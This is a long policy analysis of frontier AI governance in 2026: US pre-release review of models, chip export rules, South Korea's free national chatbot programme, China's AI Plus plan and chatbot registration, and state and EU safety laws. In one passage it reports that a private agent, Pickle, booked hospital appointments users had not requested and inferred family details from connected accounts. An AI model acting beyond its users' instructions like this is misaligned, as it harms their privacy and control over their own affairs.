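OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 model series to the public on 26 June. Two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the American government had asked a company to hold back a model before its launch.

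OpenAI agreed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" when he announced it. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The company cooperated because it thought this was the quickest way to a wide release.

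OpenAI did not consider the model critically dangerous, based on its own tests. The strongest version, Sol, had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox web browsers but had not built a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI added that such tests can't cover every way people might use a model, which is a fair argument for releasing it in stages. But officials did not say publicly what they hoped to learn during the wait. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved the release, and Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* gives the launch date as 9 July.

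| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 9 June, to the public | 9 June, to vetted partners | 26 June, to approved partners |
| What the government did | Required a licence for foreign users, 12 June | The same | Asked for a limited launch |
| Legal basis | Export control law | The same | None, a request |
| Who lost access | Everyone | Everyone | The public, until launch |
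| How it ended | Controls lifted 30 June, back 1 July | Some US partners from 26 June, controls lifted 30 June | Public launch on 9 July |

The request to OpenAI came less than two weeks after the letter to Anthropic and was gentler. OpenAI described its case as voluntary, but any company considering such a request in late June knew what had just happened to Anthropic.

### A finished framework that nobody outside can read

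The order's deadline was 1 August, and on Monday 3 August the White House said the voluntary framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials explained the framework to invited companies. They did not plan to publish it, although Trump's order made only the benchmark and the threshold secret. The framework was unclassified, but an official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

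Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a covered model is a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define those abilities or risks. During the 30 days, the government keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it and logs who does. Officials from several agencies take part. They encouraged companies to hand over nearly finished versions, so testers see roughly what the public will get but have little time to ask for changes.

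The framework leaves out open-weight models, which is a large gap because review before release matters most for models that nobody can recall afterwards. Officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding them, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Even then, the review would cover only developers who chose to join, and the strongest open-weight models come from China.

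Semafor reported that many smaller companies with less advanced models expected the framework to leave them out, and that companies without an invitation might not volunteer because they knew too little about the terms. Fortune (2026) found criticism on all sides. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants firmer AI rules, called the framework a rulebook for protecting the public and objected that only the companies knew what was in it.

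### The quarrel over British testing

Nobody outside the meetings could tell whether a foreign government might count as a trusted partner. This uncertainty became a diplomatic problem in September, when the White House wanted American officials to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute did. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the reason as "because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to give the institute a new model.

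The British institute had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch in June, so the request ended an arrangement that was already working. It also removed a second opinion after CAISI had stopped publishing its findings. A foreign tester with its own staff might catch a fault that American testers missed.

The request lasted only a few weeks. Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the administration had reversed it and that American companies could again share unreleased models with the institute. The Straits Times, in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), saw a softer American attitude to international safety work. Officials made this change quietly and could undo it the same way.

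### Is it a licence?

The earliest commentators on the order took its disclaimer at face value. On the day Trump signed it, WilmerHale told clients in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that it imposed no licence requirement, compulsory test or government veto, and that developers would still decide when to release. The law firm considered the order much lighter than the rules in the European Union or China. Altman said it "gets the balance right". Both judgments came before the letter to Anthropic.

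*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues instead that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step does. The government sets the standard for a model, helps to decide who gets it early and has shown that it can stop a release. After the export controls, every government request carried an implied threat. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, also calls it "de facto licensing", so the criticism comes from more than one political camp.

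The government's action on Fable 5 was closer to a recall than to a licence in the strict sense, because Anthropic launched the model without permission and the government stepped in afterwards. GPT-5.6 fits the definition of a licence better, since OpenAI was ready to launch and waited for approval, even though no rule required it to.

Without published records, outsiders can't tell whether the review has been a quick formality or a real check on releases since August. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public on 1 September and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). That was 29 days after the White House announced the finished framework. Officials may have used most of the 30 days they were allowed, or finished in a week.

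The center's worries about abuse are partly hypothetical. It imagines a president giving one political party early access to a new model, or holding up a rival of a company in which his family has invested, but it has no evidence that either has happened. It does point to the administration's long fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had tried to exclude from government work earlier in the year. The center accepts that the June controls may have been legitimate and that Congress might need to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, provided that courts can review how presidents use that power.

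De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, takes a middle position that seems to me the most useful, because it separates the idea from the way officials have carried it out. She thinks that security review before release is reasonable, since governments have reviewed technologies with military uses for decades. What she objects to is review with no fixed rules. Her questions are practical:

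- what makes a model covered
- how long a review can last, and what happens when the time runs out
- who gets early access and why, given that about 100 organisations had it by August with no published criteria
- how a developer can challenge a decision
- what officials will tell the public

The government can publish a threshold for review without giving away secrets. For decades it published the key lengths at which encryption products needed an export licence, while keeping its codebreaking methods secret. De Mooy would do the same for AI models, with a public threshold so that developers know whether to expect a review, and a classified test for the review itself. She would also let a model go ahead automatically when the review period ends, unless officials name a legal power to stop it.

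The usual proposal for a public threshold is the amount of computing used in training, which is easy to measure in advance. But developers can stay just below the threshold, and later training that uses little computing can make a model much more capable without putting it over. De Mooy treats such a number only as a first screen, though even that would give a developer more warning than Anthropic had in June.

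Nuclear applicants in the 1960s faced long waits and vague standards, but they knew which body would decide, and the process included a public hearing. The American AI review has so far been much faster than nuclear licensing and much less transparent.

### The government as a customer

Tillipman, who writes about government contracting, thinks people arguing over the word "voluntary" are missing where the pressure will come from. The big AI companies all sell to the federal government and want to sell more. They had also seen that a dispute with the government could threaten their sales. Earlier in 2026, a contract dispute led the government to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and order agencies to stop using its products, though a court temporarily blocked both measures.

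She describes three ways buying rules could make the review compulsory without anyone calling it a licence. Congress could require it by law, as it did when it made agencies buy technology that disabled people can use, a rule that changed what companies sold to everyone. The White House could add it to the government's purchasing rules. Or an individual agency could give bidders credit for completing the review, and everyone who wanted the contract would then go through it.

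The closest precedent is FedRAMP, the federal programme for checking the security of cloud services. It began as guidance to agencies, soon became a practical requirement for selling them cloud services, and was written into law only later. AI review could spread faster because ordinary agencies cannot test a model's hacking ability and will be glad to rely on a central judgment.

The effect would reach companies that never sign a government contract. Suppose a firm sells the Energy Department an office assistant built on another company's model. If the contract requires a reviewed model, the firm has to get one, so the government's terms also reach the model's developer. The department already has a contract clause on political bias in AI that passes down to subcontractors.

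In June this was a forecast, and Tillipman did not point to a contract that already required the review. WilmerHale, which read the order far more favourably, also expected its terms to appear in purchasing standards over time. But purchasing can't explain what happened that month. Fable 5 went offline because of export law, and the greatest threat to OpenAI was probably the same treatment. Buying power works slowly and suits routine pressure. It also leaves companies more choice than a Friday letter does, because they can refuse a contract.

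Tillipman mainly objects to the secrecy. She agrees that the tests themselves should stay confidential, because developers would train their models to pass published ones. But if companies come to need a certain classified score to sell AI to the government, a company that loses business over its score might never see the standard, even if it challenges the contract award. She would give the public part of the job back to CAISI, let independent testers do some of the work, and have the NSA supply the secret details.

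### At the end of 2026

The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, listed three open questions: which models the framework covers, who can see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The reported reversal over Britain two days earlier eased the last concern but did not produce a written rule.

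The summer's temporary measures are over. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 have both been released to the public, and the Commerce Department has withdrawn its letter. But nothing in the June settlement, which Spencer Fane called a ceasefire, prevents the department from sending a similar letter to another company on the same legal theory.

Anthropic presented its six-week delay in November as its own decision. The public can tell a company's own decision from a government request only by what the company and officials choose to disclose.

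## South Korea and China: governments that spread AI themselves

The American review covers when a company may release a model. South Korea and China are also trying to get more people to use AI. The South Korean government is backing three groups of companies that will offer everyone in the country a chatbot from 15 December 2026. The Chinese government has set national adoption targets and relies on ministries, local governments and companies to meet them.

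### Three operators from six applicants

In July 2026 South Korea's science ministry promised everyone free, unlimited use of "a ChatGPT-like chatbot service" by the end of the year (Nam, 2026, *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*). Six groups applied to run the project, called AI for All, and in August the ministry chose three. The phone companies SK Telecom and KT lead one group each, and Kakao, which owns the country's main messaging app, leads the third.

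In the presentation round, the judges awarded up to 50 points for easy access and plans to win users, 30 for quality, stability and security together, and 20 for helping the Korean AI industry (김, 2026, *전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다…의미와 남은 과제는*, ZDNet Korea). The weight on access and winning users favoured companies that already had millions of customers.

Naver, the country's largest mobile platform, has its own AI model but did not apply. It was reportedly worried about the tight timetable and the requirement to use other companies' models (Nam, 2026, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*).

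The government gave the winners 512 Nvidia B200 AI chips. The top-ranked group got 256 and the others 128 each, according to 안 and 정 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수*. In return, at least half of each service's model use must come from qualifying Korean models and at least another 30% from models made by other Korean companies, leaving at most 20% for anything else. In *Can AI be a public utility?*, Han (2026) quotes a policy expert who called the project "essentially an industrial policy".

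| Lead company | Service | Main ways to reach it | Main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.ll | Phone calls, texts, app | A.X K2 |
| KT | EeumCube | App, the Daum web portal, television | Mi:dm K Pro 2.5 |
| Kakao | Dr. TalkTalk | KakaoTalk messages | Kanana |

SK Telecom's users will be able to call a number and talk to the AI without installing anything, which should help older people. The company also plans to connect its service to the government's online portal so people can get 83 kinds of official certificate through it. KT plans to tell users about public benefits they could claim.

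The trial version slipped from September to October, but the launch date has held so far. On 2 December the ministry confirmed that all three services would open on 15 December, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026). The first release will do less than the plans suggest. NIPA, the government agency running the project, expects it to be mainly a chatbot. Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for the user, such as booking train tickets, would follow in 2027 if NIPA gets the extra money.

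### Who pays, and for how many people

The ministry plans to spend 250 billion won a year on AI for All from 2027 to 2030, according to Money Today's *'AI for All'* (2026). In 2027, about 170 billion won will pay for leasing some 2,000 B200 chips, 30 billion will go directly to the three groups, and 50 billion will pay for connecting agents from outside companies. Han and Shin (2026), in *Government to Invest 250 Billion Won in 'AI for All' Next Year*, report that the ministry will probably reallocate the chips from March according to how much people use each service. An operator would then gain chips by attracting users, but not by giving safer or more accurate answers.

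The ministry expects the 2027 chips to serve about 10 million people a year, or a fifth of the population. That works out to 25,000 won per user and about 5,000 users per chip. At that rate, the 512 chips available now would serve about 2.6 million people, but each group is aiming for 5 million monthly users by the end of this year.

Nam's July estimate was about 14 times as many users per chip as the ministry assumes. It started from an Nvidia benchmark in which one chip produces about 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second. If each person asks four questions a day and gets 500-token answers, and peak demand is six times the average, 256 chips could serve 18.4 million people a day.

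The benchmark used a model with 70 billion parameters, but SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion. Bigger models usually need more computing for each answer, and agents that work through a task in many steps need even more. Nam points out that a smaller model would be cheaper to run but worse at difficult questions. The ministry also expects the operators to invest their own money, so they will have to choose between paying for more chips and offering a weaker service.

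In July the president's policy chief said the government would bear the early risks and step back once the market could support itself, according to 최 (2026), in *靑 김용범 “모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장”*. The ministry will let the companies charge for some extras as long as the basic functions stay free. But nobody has shown that a free national chatbot can pay for itself, and government support can be hard to withdraw, as the American farm loan programme showed.

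### The president's data dividend

On 1 December, two weeks before the launch, President Lee Jae-myung told his cabinet that he would prefer the service not to be completely free. He suggested a "data dividend" of economic benefits for people who share records of how they use it, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). Heavier users would get more, according to 박's *李대통령 "'모두의 AI' 많이 쓰면 혜택"…'데이터 배당' 제안* (2026).

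Lee thinks people value a service more when it has a price. Officials may now discuss charging a subscription and returning at least as much in local currency, which people can spend at nearby businesses, according to 최 (2026), *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까*. The refund could leave users no worse off, but people with little money would have to pay the fee before getting it back.

A data dividend would also create a privacy problem, because people tell chatbots about their health, debts and families, and the poorest would have the strongest reason to sell those records. Rewarding heavier use could also encourage people to ask pointless questions on taxpayer-funded chips. Lee argues for public AI on the grounds that the country should control its data, and he cited a breach involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Keeping data in South Korea protects it from foreign companies, but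 Korean companies could still misuse it.

### What the operators have to do about safety

The ministry required security checks before the trial version opened. The national privacy regulator, the internet security agency and South Korea's AI Safety Institute were to take part. In October the government also planned a closed inspection of the trial services, according to *'모두의 AI' 16일 정부 첫 점검…SKT·KT·카카오가 꺼낸 승부수는* (김, 2026).

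The checks on agents are less developed. 이 (2026) reports in *'모두의 AI'도 에이전트 부작용 대비…NIPA "안전조치 강화"* that NIPA's head, Park Yun-kyu, admitted in November that the planners had at first given little weight to problems with agents. By then a private agent called Pickle had phoned hospitals to make appointments its users hadn't asked for and had worked out personal details about their families from connected accounts. NIPA and the three groups are now discussing shared rules on privacy, security and safeguards. Starting with a chatbot gives them some time to agree on the rules before the agents launch.

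It is also unclear who would compensate a user if, for example, an AI wrongly explained how to claim the basic pension, a case raised by Kim Jang-kyom, an opposition member of the National Assembly. Each service combines several companies and models, so the user might not know whom to blame. The ministry has since said it will discuss terms of use that oblige the companies to receive complaints, investigate them and deal with compensation. It may also give users access to their own records, which they would need to prove what the AI told them (서, 2026, *정부, '모두의 AI' 피해 책임 '이용약관'에 명시 추진⋯이용내역 공개하는 쪽으로*). Kim wants access to those records to be a legal right instead of a recommendation.

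Alongside these plans, South Korea has a general law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (Haggard, 2026) describes it as the first comprehensive AI law fully in force in any country. The Act places extra safety duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It also requires risk management in ten "high-impact" areas, including healthcare, hiring and public services. The government promised not to fine companies under the Act for at least the first year.

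An AI that decided who received a pension would fairly clearly count as high-impact. A chatbot that only explains the rules could cost someone the same money if it gets them wrong, but it is much less clear that the Act's stricter duties would apply to it. The Act also does not define an agent, and the ministry is considering an amendment to add a definition.

Researchers at a state-funded institute are drafting a guide for companies that offer agents. They want companies to explain what an agent may do, when it needs the user's approval, how to stop it and how to seek compensation. The guide won't be ready this year. At the conference where they presented the draft, a member of the president's AI strategy committee argued that the agent's provider and the payment company should be liable first for a purchase the user didn't order (안, 2026, *AI가 멋대로 결제해도 이용자 책임?*).

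The ministry could require operators to handle complaints and keep user records as a condition of receiving the chips, which they need more than anything else it can offer. Its leverage is strongest before the services launch and users come to depend on them.

### Will people use it, and will it help them?

About 23 million South Koreans already use generative AI. Some 21 million use the free versions of foreign services, which limit daily use. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, says the Korean service will be almost 90% as good as some paid foreign ones, but he didn't explain how he measured this. In August the head of 42Maru, a Korean AI company, said benchmarks and public trials showed that Korean models could not yet compete with foreign ones. A lower-quality service with no limit could still be useful to someone who keeps reaching ChatGPT's daily limit.

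Pickle is a more direct competitor for the agents. It passed 400,000 monthly users in just over 40 days and became the most downloaded free app in Apple's Korean store (Nam, 2026, *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle*). The three mobile carriers restrict agents from calling their customer service lines on a user's behalf, mainly because the lines need to check who is calling. That is a reasonable concern, but SK Telecom and KT are about to offer their own agents. If those agents could call the lines while Pickle could not, the public programme would be protecting its operators from a competitor.

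User numbers may also be a poor measure of success. SK Telecom's assistant already has more than 10 million monthly users, twice the group's target, and the company will rebrand it as A.ll. The group could therefore meet its target without reaching anyone new. Applying Mazzucato and Rodrik's test of whether a subsidy changes what firms do would require counting people who had not used AI before.

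Haggard argues that governments can provide access to AI by choosing operators and supplying chips, but that whether people benefit depends on how AI affects their work and the decisions made about them. South Korea has yet to build the capacity to evaluate these effects. Access alone may not be enough for businesses either. About 49% of large Korean companies use AI, against 29% of small and medium-sized ones, and use is more than twice as common around Seoul as elsewhere. A free chatbot may help a shopkeeper draft an advertisement, but it won't install software in a factory or train the staff.

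### China's AI Plus plan

The Chinese government's plan is aimed much more at businesses. The State Council, China's cabinet, published it in August 2025 and called it "AI Plus", which means adding AI to existing industries and services. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants the adoption rate of new smart devices, AI agents and similar products to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035 it expects AI to be used throughout the economy and society.

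The plan gives no method for calculating those percentages, which could refer to people, companies or devices. If a phone with a built-in AI assistant counts, people could meet much of the target just by replacing their old phones.

The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, coordinates the work, and ministries write more specific plans for their own sectors. In September 2025 the energy authorities set 2027 targets of at least five specialised models in use in power, coal, oil and gas, ten demonstration projects and a hundred typical uses. Cities also pay part of the cost. Shanghai had already announced vouchers worth 1 billion yuan that companies could use towards computing power, models and data.

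Local officials have a career interest in meeting central targets, so they may push companies to adopt AI whether or not it works well. The Australian insulation scheme had a similar weakness, because it counted insulated ceilings much faster than it inspected them. The State Council did ask officials to guard against false answers, discrimination and models whose decisions nobody can explain. It also asked for rules that tolerate failed experiments, an approach that is sensible for a scheduling tool but much riskier for a power grid.

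### Permission to serve the public

China's strongest control is over who may offer a chatbot. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose public AI service could shape opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This is called a "filing", but in practice companies wait for approval before opening a service. Baidu, for example, opened its chatbot to everyone at the end of August 2023, after it was cleared. By March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services.

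A 2024 technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, from threats to state power to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. The limit on needless refusals is a good idea, since a model could otherwise pass by refusing almost everything.

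But a model can pass with 100 bad answers in 1,000, and the test mostly covers what a chatbot writes. It is not designed to test whether a model could break into a computer network, which the American review does. The rules also require content to reflect "core socialist values", so the same test that screens for racist answers enforces political censorship. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video.

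The registration rules don't cover AI that a company or research institute uses internally without offering it to the public. Much of AI Plus is internal use of this kind, in factories, mines and offices. Other laws still apply to those workplaces, but the assessment for chatbots does not.

### How far adoption has come

The best measure of progress is the number of people using generative AI, though the State Council's targets use a different measure. China's official internet survey counted 249 million users in December 2024, 515 million in June 2025 and 602 million in December 2025, or about 43% of the population. South Korea's survey found 44.5% in 2025, though the two surveys may define a user differently.

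About three-quarters of China's growth in AI adoption in 2025 came in the first half of the year, before the State Council published the plan. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a popular free chatbot that January. People were adopting AI quickly without a national target, so passing 70% in 2027 wouldn't by itself prove the plan worked. It would be more useful to know whether companies in the sectors with ministry plans adopted AI faster than similar companies elsewhere, and whether it improved their output.

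### Supply and price, or targets and permission

Because the South Korean government pays for AI for All, it can set the price, require Korean models and move chips from one operator to another. It doesn't have this control over the rest of the market, where people can still use ChatGPT or Pickle. That competition puts useful pressure on quality, but a safety condition attached to the chips would bind only three groups of companies, and the government needs the AI Basic Act to reach everyone else.

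China could use registration to apply a new safety rule to every public chatbot, including those that receive no public money. Foreign services that haven't registered can't legally serve the Chinese public, so users unhappy with the rules have few legal alternatives. The government has much less direct control over price and supply, which depend on competing companies and local subsidies. Companies that miss its adoption targets face no penalty.

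Both governments promote the technology they are supposed to check. In China the planning agency and the internet regulator are separate bodies, though both answer to the same leadership. In South Korea the science ministry runs AI for All and also administers the AI Basic Act, much as the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed reactors. If the final checks find a serious fault before 15 December, the ministry that promised that date will have to decide whether to postpone.

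## Which of these mechanisms could be applied to frontier AI

South Korea's chips and China's registration rules give those governments power over companies at home. Neither government has much influence over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the strongest models and answer mainly to American law. A lever over those companies works only if somebody has the legal power to use it and it controls something they can't easily do without. At the start of December 2026 the seven levers compare like this:

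| Lever | Who would hold it | Legal basis today | Would it bind the leading American companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional finance | Governments that pay for compute | Ordinary spending powers | Hardly, because they can raise their own money |
| Bottleneck control | US Commerce Department | Export law | Very little at home |
| Standards, through purchasing | Government buyers | Contracting rules | Yes, if they want the contracts |
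| Safety code with inspection | American states, the European Union | SB 53 and similar laws, the EU AI Act | Yes, though they write much of the code |
| Schedule, with a pause at set thresholds | The companies | None | Only those that agree |
| Licence | Congress would have to create one | None for releases | Yes |
| Universal service | Governments that fund it | Ordinary spending powers | Only operators that take the money |

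### Public money and public computers

The Rural Electrification Administration could set terms because farmers had almost nowhere else to borrow. The AI version would offer compute to people who can't afford enough of it. The European Union has a plan of this kind for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres that would be paid for jointly with public and private money. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in November 2026 that there would be seven, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua.

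Governments have begun smaller schemes for researchers. In 2024 the National Science Foundation, which once ran the internet's backbone, began a pilot of a National AI Research Resource that gives academics computing time. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

The operator of a public computing centre could attach safety terms to its use. For example, it could refuse to train a model until the developer agreed to test it for hacking ability before publishing the weights. The American review of new models excludes open-weight models, so these terms would cover some developers that the review misses. The operator could also check compliance fairly easily, because the work would run on its own machines.

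The leading companies would have little reason to accept conditional compute. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November, the Associated Press reported. That is more than twice what Europe plans to spend on all seven centres. American power companies turned down cheap public loans in 1935 over a condition on rates, and today's AI companies need public money even less. The conditions could bind universities, start-ups and perhaps European developers trying to catch up.

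Land and permits may give a government more leverage than cash. In Executive Order 14141 of January 2025, President Biden told agencies to lease federal sites for AI data centres on terms that included clean power and security. President Trump revoked it that July. His Executive Order 14318 speeds up permits for data centres and offers them loans, grants and tax incentives. Projects qualify mainly by size, such as $500 million of investment or more than 100 megawatts of new demand. In Mazzucato and Rodrik's terms, the order is closer to an incentive than a condition.

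A later government could write safety terms into the leases for federal land. The terms would bind a company for as long as it used the site, just as the farm cooperatives had to follow the government's accounting rules until they repaid their loans. But a company that disliked the terms could build on private land, so this would work best where sites with enough power are scarce.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent

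The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In May 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026) issued guidance telling sellers that they also needed a licence to sell to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. But a Chinese company could still rent time on the same chips in someone else's data centre.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone selling or moving advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers compute provided to companies based elsewhere if their ultimate parent is in one of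 those places.

The rule defines "significant" by total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. The limit is 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Companies train frontier models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so the limit is far below what a serious competitor needs.

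Several details make the rule hard to get around:

- Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a company can't split its customers between small sites.
- The rule covers a change of use after the original sale, even if the current owner of the chips had no part in that sale.
- Data centres that were already providing this much compute have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

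The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that middlemen there pass them on. Qualifying American-owned buyers are exempt. BIS, the bureau that has to enforce the rule, said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it.

The rule could slow Chinese developers considerably. Unnamed sources told the Business Times that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these data centres. Those sources have an interest in the outcome, and a developer could partly make up for lost chips by using Chinese ones or training more efficiently.

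Governments can put conditions on chip exports as well as ban them. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing some chip sales to China, including sales of the H200, case by case instead of presuming it would deny them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the terms, which include proof of enough supply for American buyers, independent testing in the United States, and checks on customers and remote users. These terms concern who gets the computing power, so a Chinese developer could meet all of them and still release a model without testing whether it helps people make weapons.

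Export law gives the government much less control over American developers, because it covers foreign access rather than domestic training. Congress would have to pass a new law to attach safety terms to large domestic clusters. The November rule also weakened a related control by deleting the export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. The letter that took Fable 5 offline in June relied on other provisions, so the department could still try something similar.

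### What a government buyer can ask for

Government purchasing is easier to extend to the leading companies, because they all want to sell to federal agencies and the agencies already have the legal power to set terms. Tillipman showed how the voluntary American review could become compulsory through these terms. Deciding what a contract should require is harder.

OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that includes a procurement gate, a rule that only companies meeting certain safety requirements can sell their models to the government. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a markup of the proposal by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, objects that its most important requirements depend on methods and assessors that don't yet exist. These requirements include the gate itself, the tests for severe risks and the outside audits. The markup describes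 them as several years of work that the proposal compresses into single sentences.

The British grid could enforce 50 hertz because any engineer could measure it. But if agencies require a safety certificate for frontier AI before anyone has agreed how to earn one, companies will pass whichever test is available, and the certificate will be hard to withdraw later. Agencies could start with what they can check now, such as whether a company protects its weights, keeps logs and reports incidents.

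In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes plans to work with companies on good practice that could later become formal standards. The institute says it does not want to impose requirements. This work could produce the missing methods, which a government buyer could then write into contracts. Until that happens, developers can ignore them.

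Purchasing terms also apply only to what a company sells, unless the buyer asks for terms covering the whole company. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news service, reports that Anthropic has three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. On Anthropic's own combined measure of ability, the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. A contract for Fable 5.2 alone would not cover how Anthropic's staff use the other three.

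### California's code and its coverage

California's SB 53 covers more of a company's conduct than a purchase contract does. Since January 2026, the law has required each large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model, report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and send the state summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses internally. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for these companies.

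The developer writes its own framework. This is a bit like letting each steamboat owner in 1852 choose a pressure limit and then fining those who exceeded it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and South Korea's Naver. The policies have a similar structure, setting thresholds at which a model's abilities would become dangerous and describing how to protect its weights and limit its use once it reaches them.

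*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer, defends this approach. AI changes so fast that a detailed code might lock in bad rules, but waiting for certainty could expose people to serious harm. California therefore lets companies use their own expertise and requires them to produce evidence that officials can check. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The report accepts that California still needs more people who can test models and assess companies, better information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research to build better AI systems.

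The first year therefore shows that states can impose a disclosure rule on the leading companies, but not whether the rule has prevented any harm. Experienced people are also scarce. Since working on the Carnegie report, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The state needs their expertise, but inspectors will find it harder to stay independent if the same small group keeps moving between companies and government.

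A more immediate problem is that SB 53 may not cover the models it was written for. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, often far fewer, including some that were the most capable available. The law also counts operations used in later fine-tuning, but if the totals are still below the threshold, most of the year's Claude models fall outside its definition.

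De Mooy's worry that developers could train with less compute and stay under a threshold may already have come true, without anyone trying to avoid the law. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, a lower threshold than California's. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would be at four times the European threshold but only 40% of California's. Lowering California's threshold would help for a while. A definition based on what models can do would last longer, but only if there were tests that everyone accepted.

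### Europe's missing standards

The European Union has the strongest formal powers over general-purpose models of any Western government. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, secure them and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, examine a model, fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover and, if necessary, order the model off the European market. The Act scheduled these enforcement powers to begin in August 2026.

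The EU AI Act relies heavily on technical standards to explain how companies can comply. European standards bodies missed their deadline for the standards on high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for those uses, partly because the standards weren't ready.

For frontier models, the Commission substitutes a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they meet their duties. Meta refused to sign in 2025. A company that refuses must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Officials then have to judge its evidence case by case, which is slow, as the Atomic Energy Commission found with reactors in the 1960s.

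The European mechanism can bind American companies because they want European customers. But a company can release a model in Europe later or not at all. That protects Europeans from the risks of using it directly, but the model can still cause harm elsewhere, including harm that spreads over the internet.

### Who would do the inspecting?

A code needs inspectors, and at the leading AI companies, inspectors mostly have access only because the companies allow it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI research inside the company. METR had unusually wide access, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster.

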